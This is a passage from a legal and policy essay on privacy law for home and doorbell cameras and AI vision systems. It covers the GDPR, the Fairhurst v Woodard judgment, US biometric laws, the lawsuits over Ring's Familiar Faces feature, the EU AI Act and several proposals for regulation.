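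Whether the GDPR applies to a home camera depends on where the camera points. It covers a doorbell camera that catches a strip of pavement, even if the camera only records. It may not cover a living-room camera that transcribes everything a dinner guest says, although most guests would mind that far more.

### A neighbour's cameras in England

Britain kept the European rules after leaving the EU. The best-known British case about a doorbell camera is *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), in which Mary Fairhurst sued a neighbour, Jon Woodard, in the County Court at Oxford. His Ring doorbell recorded sound as well as video. A second camera, on top of his garden shed, overlooked a shared car park (Chambers and Partners, 2021). A third, which he had put on another neighbour's wall with permission, covered a driveway.

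Fairhurst sued for harassment, nuisance and breach of data protection law. Hunton's *UK Homeowner's Use of Ring Security Camera Found to Infringe UK GDPR* reports that the nuisance claim failed and the other two succeeded. Woodard argued that he needed the cameras to prevent crime. Judge Melissa Clarke accepted crime prevention as a legitimate aim but considered each device separately. She allowed the doorbell's video because it caught Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past. She did not accept the driveway camera, because it mostly filmed other people's space.

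Audio recording counted heavily against Woodard. The devices could pick up speech from about 40 feet away, according to the Gazette, a local newspaper, so they could record conversations between people who did not know they were within range. Clarke thought Woodard could have prevented crime with something less intrusive. The harassment finding rested on his behaviour, including misleading Fairhurst about what the cameras did.

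Fairhurst was entitled to compensation, but Clarke left the amount to a later hearing. The judgment doesn't bind other courts because it came from a county court, but it is a useful example of a judge approving one function of a doorbell and rejecting another. Preston (2021), in *Fairhurst v Woodard, Neighbour CCTV harassment and data protection claim succeeds*, treats it as a warning to people installing home security systems.

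Fairhurst had to bring the case herself. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says it is unlikely to take enforcement action against a household over a camera. A neighbour with a complaint must therefore be willing to sue, and needs money and evidence to do so.

### Does a log or a list of faces change the result?

If Ryneš had owned a vision agent, his disk would have held captions as well as video. A caption such as "woman from number 12 leaves, 07:40" is personal data because it relates to somebody identifiable. The Court of Justice accepts an address book as a household record even though it contains other people's details, but an owner has a weak case for treating a caption log the same way when the camera points at the street, because the owner is still monitoring a public space.

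A log is more likely to change the balance of interests than whether the law applies. Ryneš kept only as much video as his disk could hold and had no monitor for watching people live. It's much harder to argue that protecting windows requires a searchable record of when each neighbour came home over the past three years. An owner who deleted the log after a month, or recorded only events at his own door, would have a better case.

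The GDPR puts biometric data used to identify somebody, such as faceprints, in a special category alongside health records, and a legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing it. The owner would normally need explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions, such as a legal claim. In guidelines adopted in 2020, the European Data Protection Board gave the example of a hotel whose cameras recognise VIP guests. The VIPs have agreed, but the system has to scan everybody to find them, so the hotel needs every guest's consent. A doorbell camera that looks for friends among the people on a pavement has the same problem.

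If the camera films only the owner's porch, though, the household exemption may cover the face list too. Courts haven't settled whether scanning every courier's face on private property is "purely" a household activity.

### American law punishes particular conduct

The United States has no general privacy law that makes householders responsible for the data their cameras collect, so a victim has to show that the owner violated a particular law.

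Voyeurism laws typically cover secret recording of someone who is undressed, or who is in a place such as a bathroom where people expect privacy. They would cover a hidden camera in a guest room, but not a camera that films a neighbour's front path every day for a year.

Stalking and harassment laws come closer to that case because they deal with repeated conduct. The federal stalking statute mentions placing someone under surveillance, but prosecutors must prove an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, and that the conduct caused, or was likely to cause, fear or serious distress. A man who secretly uses software to record his former wife's movements may deny any such intent, and she can't be frightened by a log she doesn't know exists. These laws work better once he uses the information, for example by turning up wherever she goes.

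The law regulates sound more tightly than pictures, as in the Oxford case. Federal wiretapping law generally allows a recording if one participant in the conversation agrees, but about a dozen states require everyone's consent in at least some cases. When two visitors talk to each other on a porch while the owner is out, no participant may have agreed. The owner's best defence is that people standing beside a visible doorbell can't reasonably expect privacy. Companies face this risk too. *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2021), a suit over recordings by the Alexa assistant, relies on federal wiretapping law and the wiretapping laws of nine states.

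Wiretapping law doesn't cover a camera that records no sound, even if a model describes everyone in the footage. The people it films can sue for intrusion upon seclusion, a common-law claim that many states recognise, but they have to show that the intrusion was highly offensive and reached something private. Someone filmed on a public pavement will usually struggle to show this.

### How Familiar Faces handles people who never agreed

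A few American states regulate face recognition, and their laws affect companies such as Ring, which began releasing a feature called Familiar Faces in December 2025. An owner who turns it on can label people so that an alert reads "Emma at Front Door". EFF points out that to find Emma, the software has to scan everyone who approaches, including canvassers, postal workers and children selling cookies.

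When Senator Markey asked how Ring would notify these people and get their consent, Amazon answered both questions by saying that customers agree to use its products lawfully and see a message in the app reminding them that they may need consent. EFF got a similar response when it asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone except camera owners. Amazon therefore leaves this duty to its customers, though it makes the faceprints on its own servers.

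Ring has described the deletion rules differently at different times:

| Where Ring or Amazon described them | Unnamed faces | Named faces |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to EFF, 2025 | Deleted if the person isn't seen again within the customer's video storage period, 30 to 180 days | Deleted when the customer chooses |
| Letter to Markey, November 2025 | Deleted after 30 days | Deleted when the customer chooses |
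| Support pages, as reported in June 2026 | Deleted after 30 days without recognition | Deleted after 180 days without recognition |

The last row comes from Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*. The time limits in that row are an improvement for people who visit once. A courier who comes twice a week gains nothing, because each delivery restarts the limit, so the software could keep her faceprint for years even if no one ever names her.

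Anyone who wants their data deleted sooner has to ask the camera's owner. Markey (2026) objected that people would have to make a separate request to every home they visit. A courier who makes 150 stops a day would encounter about 40 video doorbells if 27% of the homes have one. If one in ten of those doorbells matched faces, she would need to make about four requests a day, but she couldn't tell which homes to ask.

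Amazon can't easily handle such requests centrally. When EFF asked whether Ring could identify every camera that had detected a particular face, the company said no. That limits what police can demand, but it also means Ring can't find and delete a courier's faceprints across its customers' accounts, and a tool that could find them could also be used to track her.

### Why Illinois and Texas are different

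Illinois, Texas and Portland are the only places in the United States where Ring withholds Familiar Faces. Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private entity to give written notice and get a signed release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and to publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. At the lower rate, a company that scanned a million people without consent could owe $1 billion, even though a 2024 amendment stopped plaintiffs from collecting separately for each repeated scan.

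In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. These penalties have led to large settlements. Google paid Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims that included face scanning by its Nest cameras, according to EFF. Facebook paid $650 million in Illinois over automatic photo tagging, and its parent company, Meta, later paid Texas $1.4 billion in a similar case.

Where Ring offers Familiar Faces seems to depend on the risk of penalties as well as the law's wording. Ring launched the feature in Britain in April 2026, although British law treats faceprints as a special category of data that normally requires explicit consent. Biometric Update reports that the British version prompts owners to obtain this consent "where required by law". Ring seems to consider large damages in Illinois and Texas a more serious risk than enforcement in Britain.

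EFF argues that Amazon could break the law in other states too. At least 16 have general privacy laws that often require consent before a company collects sensitive data, and Maryland's essentially prohibits companies from collecting bystanders' biometrics. In most of these states only regulators can enforce the rules, but a 2023 Washington law lets individuals sue.

### The case against Ring

On 1 June 2026, Charles Sigwalt of Virginia sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle (*Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc. and Ring LLC*, 2026). He alleges that the Familiar Faces feature scanned him at the homes of friends and relatives without his consent. He proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose facial data it had collected.

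Claims Journal's *Amazon's Ring Sued Over Facial Recognition Feature* (2026) reports that he is seeking at least $5 million for the group. That is the minimum for bringing this kind of class action in federal court, so it is weak evidence of what the case might be worth. Divided among a million people, it would be $5 each.

Sigwalt couldn't use the Illinois act, so his lawyers relied on older and more general laws. They accused Ring of unfair business practices, using people's likenesses for trade, computer invasion of privacy, intrusion upon seclusion, negligence and unjust enrichment. They also cited Virginia's data protection act, which looks like a poor fit because only the state's attorney general can enforce it and its definition of biometric data excludes data generated from photographs and video. The likeness claim has a different weakness, because the Virginia statute behind it protects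 a person's "name, portrait, or picture", and a faceprint is a list of numbers.

The comparison with Illinois may be the strongest part of the complaint. Ring has shown it can switch the feature off where the law is strict, so it can't easily argue that protecting bystanders is impossible. But complying with strict laws in three places doesn't prove that Ring broke weaker laws elsewhere.

Sigwalt's lawyers soon amended the complaint, as MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026) reported on 8 June. Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, lists the case as active under a new name, *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc. and Ring LLC*. The amended complaint is the latest step in the firm's timeline, so no court has yet ruled on these claims. Amazon declined to comment on the allegations, according to PYMNTS.

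An earlier case suggests how Ring might defend itself. In *Wise v. Ring LLC* (2022), a woman who had not bought a Ring camera sued under the Illinois act over faceprints she believed Ring had made from customers' videos. Ring argued that a face scan isn't biometric data unless the company can link it to a name, address or phone number. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the case because the woman had plausibly alleged that Ring could identify people, but he didn't decide whether it could.

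The argument became stronger in June 2024, when the federal appeals court that covers Washington ruled for Facebook in a similar case brought on behalf of people who didn't use the site (Mintz, *String Of Numbers Or Identifier*, 2024). The court accepted that the Illinois act protects non-users, but found that the numbers Facebook computed from their faces couldn't identify them.

Familiar Faces complicates this defence because once an owner labels a face "Emma", Ring's servers store that name with the faceprint. The defence is strongest against claims by unlabelled strangers, who are also the least likely to have consented. Even they may be able to reply that the feature exists to recognise the same person on the next visit.

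Bloomberg Law's *Privacy Class Action Over 'Person Detection' AI Cams Moves Ahead* (2024) reports that, ten days after the Facebook decision, a judge let two DoorDash drivers and a UPS driver take their Illinois claims against Arlo, another camera company, past the first stage. Arlo sold the disputed feature as one that detects people but does not recognise them. A company can therefore face a biometric lawsuit even if its product never identifies anyone by name.

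### Who is liable when the owner runs the model?

Suppose a homeowner in Chicago installs Frigate and turns on face recognition. No company receives the faceprints, so the question is whether the law binds the homeowner.

By its wording, the Illinois biometric privacy act covers a homeowner whose doorbell camera collects faceprints. It defines a "private entity" to include any individual, and it exempts government agencies, their contractors and some financial institutions, but not households. The homeowner would need a signed release from each visitor and a public policy on deleting faceprints. If 40 regular visitors each won $1,000 in court, the homeowner would owe $40,000. A judge might still doubt that the legislature meant to regulate a doorbell this way.

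Texas law, by contrast, applies only when somebody captures a biometric identifier "for a commercial purpose", so an ordinary household is exempt. It probably covers a shop that runs the same software on its own computer.

| Law | Matching on a company's servers | Matching on the owner's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric act | Company, and possibly the owner | Owner, going by the text |
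| Texas biometric law | Company | A business, but not a household |
| GDPR | Company, and the owner if the camera films a public space | Owner, if the camera films a public space |

The software's developer will usually avoid liability in both states. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court dismissed a case against Apple over face and fingerprint unlocking, reasoning that Apple didn't possess or collect data that stayed on users' devices and under their control. Those users had scanned themselves, whereas a courier whose face is scanned by Frigate never chose to use it. But Frigate's developer still receives no data from her face.

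Lawyers also have little reason to sue homeowners. A class action against Ring could cover millions of people, while one against a homeowner might cover a few dozen and recover less than it costs to bring. A visitor who found out about the software might still sue over a personal dispute, as Fairhurst did.

Illinois's biometric law expressly excludes photographs, tattoo descriptions and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour. Texas's law lists only a few biometric identifiers, including records of face geometry. A camera owner in either state can therefore search for "tall man with a neck tattoo" without collecting a biometric identifier, as long as the software doesn't measure the face. European law is broader because it treats a description of an identifiable person as personal data, however the software produced it.

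### What makers have to do

The EU's AI Act places different duties on companies that supply AI systems and people who use them. Individuals who use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity" are exempt from the user duties. It's unclear whether courts will read that phrase as narrowly as they read the GDPR's household exemption. Someone whose doorbell camera films the street might be bound by the GDPR but exempt from the AI Act.

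Suppliers have no such exemption. Since February 2025 they have been banned from selling systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security footage, or that use faces to deduce people's race, religion or politics.

The act also classes "remote biometric identification" as high-risk. The term means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. A doorbell that recognises callers seems to fit that definition, although lawmakers were mainly thinking of systems that scan crowds. If it does, the manufacturer has to assess risks, test accuracy, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

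The AI Act partially exempts free software, but not banned or high-risk systems. A project that gives away a face matcher could therefore have duties under the Act, though they would be hard to enforce against volunteers in another country.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for home security cameras, which it lists among "important" products that face stricter checks. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They will also have to limit the data a product processes to what its purpose requires. That could become a fairly important privacy rule, but the maker defines the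 purpose, and a company that advertises face recognition will argue that its product needs to process faces.

Britain's product security rules are narrower and have applied since 29 April 2024. They require manufacturers to avoid shared default passwords, tell people how to report a flaw, and publish how long they will provide security updates. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

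The British password rule would not have stopped the South Korean camera hackers. It lets a maker either give each device a unique password or have the user choose one, and the user can still choose a weak one, as the Korean victims did. South Korea's proposal to require complex passwords would go further.

These security rules mainly keep strangers away from the owner's footage. They don't restrict what the owner can do with it, and they cover a system the owner assembles less fully. Britain exempts most desktop and laptop computers, so its rules can cover a camera but not the computer that runs the model. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts free software that people develop outside any business.

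### Six ways to change the law

New laws could regulate the owner, the manufacturer, groups of owners or the model. The table applies the same four tests to each option as to the technical safeguards.

| Proposal | Who has to act | Does it reach an offline model? | How could an owner avoid it? | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on use | Owner, then a court if somebody complains | Yes | By hiding what the software does | Person filmed |
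| Limits on retention and sharing | Owner | Yes | By keeping secret copies | Mainly the person filmed |
| Rights for people filmed | Person filmed, then the owner | Yes | By denying that a record exists | Person filmed |
| Default rules for products | Manufacturer | Yes, if the device enforces them | By changing settings or software | Owner and person filmed |
| Rules for pooled feeds | Organiser of the network | Yes | By sharing informally | Person filmed |
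| Restrictions on open-weight models | Developers and download sites | Not for copies already downloaded | By using an existing copy | Mainly the person filmed |

A legislature could prohibit householders from matching strangers' faces without consent, or from compiling a record of a particular person's movements without good reason. An offence defined by its purpose would cover someone who tracks a neighbour by her coat, whom a rule about faceprints would miss. A careless definition could also cover a woman who records a stalker's visits as evidence, so the law would need a clear exception, like the one for legitimate interests in European law.

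Nobody can see what a computer in a spare room is doing, and few people would want inspectors to check, so a duty on use would rely on evidence that comes out later, as many laws on conduct at home already do. Ryneš's camera came to the authorities' attention because he gave his footage to the police, and Woodard's because he fell out with a neighbour. Evidence of a breach could similarly emerge when an owner confronts somebody with the log, posts a clip or ends up in a divorce court. The duty would do little about an owner who watches and never tells anyone.

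**Limits on retention.** A 30-day limit on records of people outside the household would do little unless it also covered captions and faceprints. Owners could object that some wrongs become visible only over time. If a neighbour damaged a fence every few months, the evidence of each incident would be deleted before the next. Letting owners keep clips of suspected offences would solve most of this problem, provided they couldn't mark everything as suspicious.

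Officials can't check what a home recorder has deleted, so the retention limit would depend heavily on manufacturers building it in. The limit on sharing is easier to enforce because sharing leaves evidence outside the home. Somebody who finds a clip of herself in a neighbourhood group can show it to a judge without anyone searching the owner's house.

A law could let visitors ask what a camera has recorded about them and have those records deleted. People in Europe already have such rights when a camera falls outside the household exemption, but the rights are hard to use. A passer-by has to know that a record exists, and an owner who wants to find every clip of her might use face recognition, which she objects to. A hostile owner could also learn from her request where she was and that she is worried.

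The courier could avoid the first of these problems by giving a time and place. If she asks for footage of "your front path, Tuesday, about 14:10", the owner can find it without measuring anybody's face. For faceprints on a company's servers, a better rule might require the software to discard unmatched faces immediately, leaving no faceprint for her to request. An owner acting in bad faith can still lie about what he has kept, and a right of access works best against employers and landlords, who have more to lose if a court catches them lying.

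A government could require every camera to be set by default to keep face matching off and to delete text as well as video after a short period. Officials can check compliance by buying a camera in a shop. People who rely on face matching would have to turn it on, but a clear choice during setup would make that easy.

Stalkers would change the settings, and people who build their own systems would never see them. But most owners rarely change a setting, and their cameras together film far more people than the cameras of those two groups.

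When several households pool their camera feeds, a law could require a named organiser, a stated purpose, a log of searches and a way for people to challenge an entry on a watch list. Such a law would be hard to draft, because two neighbours who compare clips after a burglary shouldn't have to register with the government, and in the United States the First Amendment protects much sharing of lawfully made recordings. The law could apply only above a certain number of homes, or only to groups that run live searches across one another's cameras.

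A network is easier to find than a single computer because it needs members, an organiser and a way to exchange data, and a member who becomes uncomfortable can report it. Project NOLA, for example, has a publicly known founder. A private chat group might escape notice but would have trouble covering a whole city.

Governments could stop developers from releasing open-weight models that identify people, or require download sites to remove them. But copies of existing models such as Qwen3.8-27B are already on people's computers and will keep working, and separate face matchers don't need a vision-language model. A ban would also hurt owners who run a model at home so that no company sees their footage, and it would push some of them back to cloud services.

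Supporters of restricting models could reasonably answer that most people won't search obscure websites for a banned model, and that future models will infer more than today's. A restriction might slow the spread of a much more capable system. But it is a blunt way to regulate a vision agent on a doorbell, because the ability to describe a courier accurately also lets an owner search for her.
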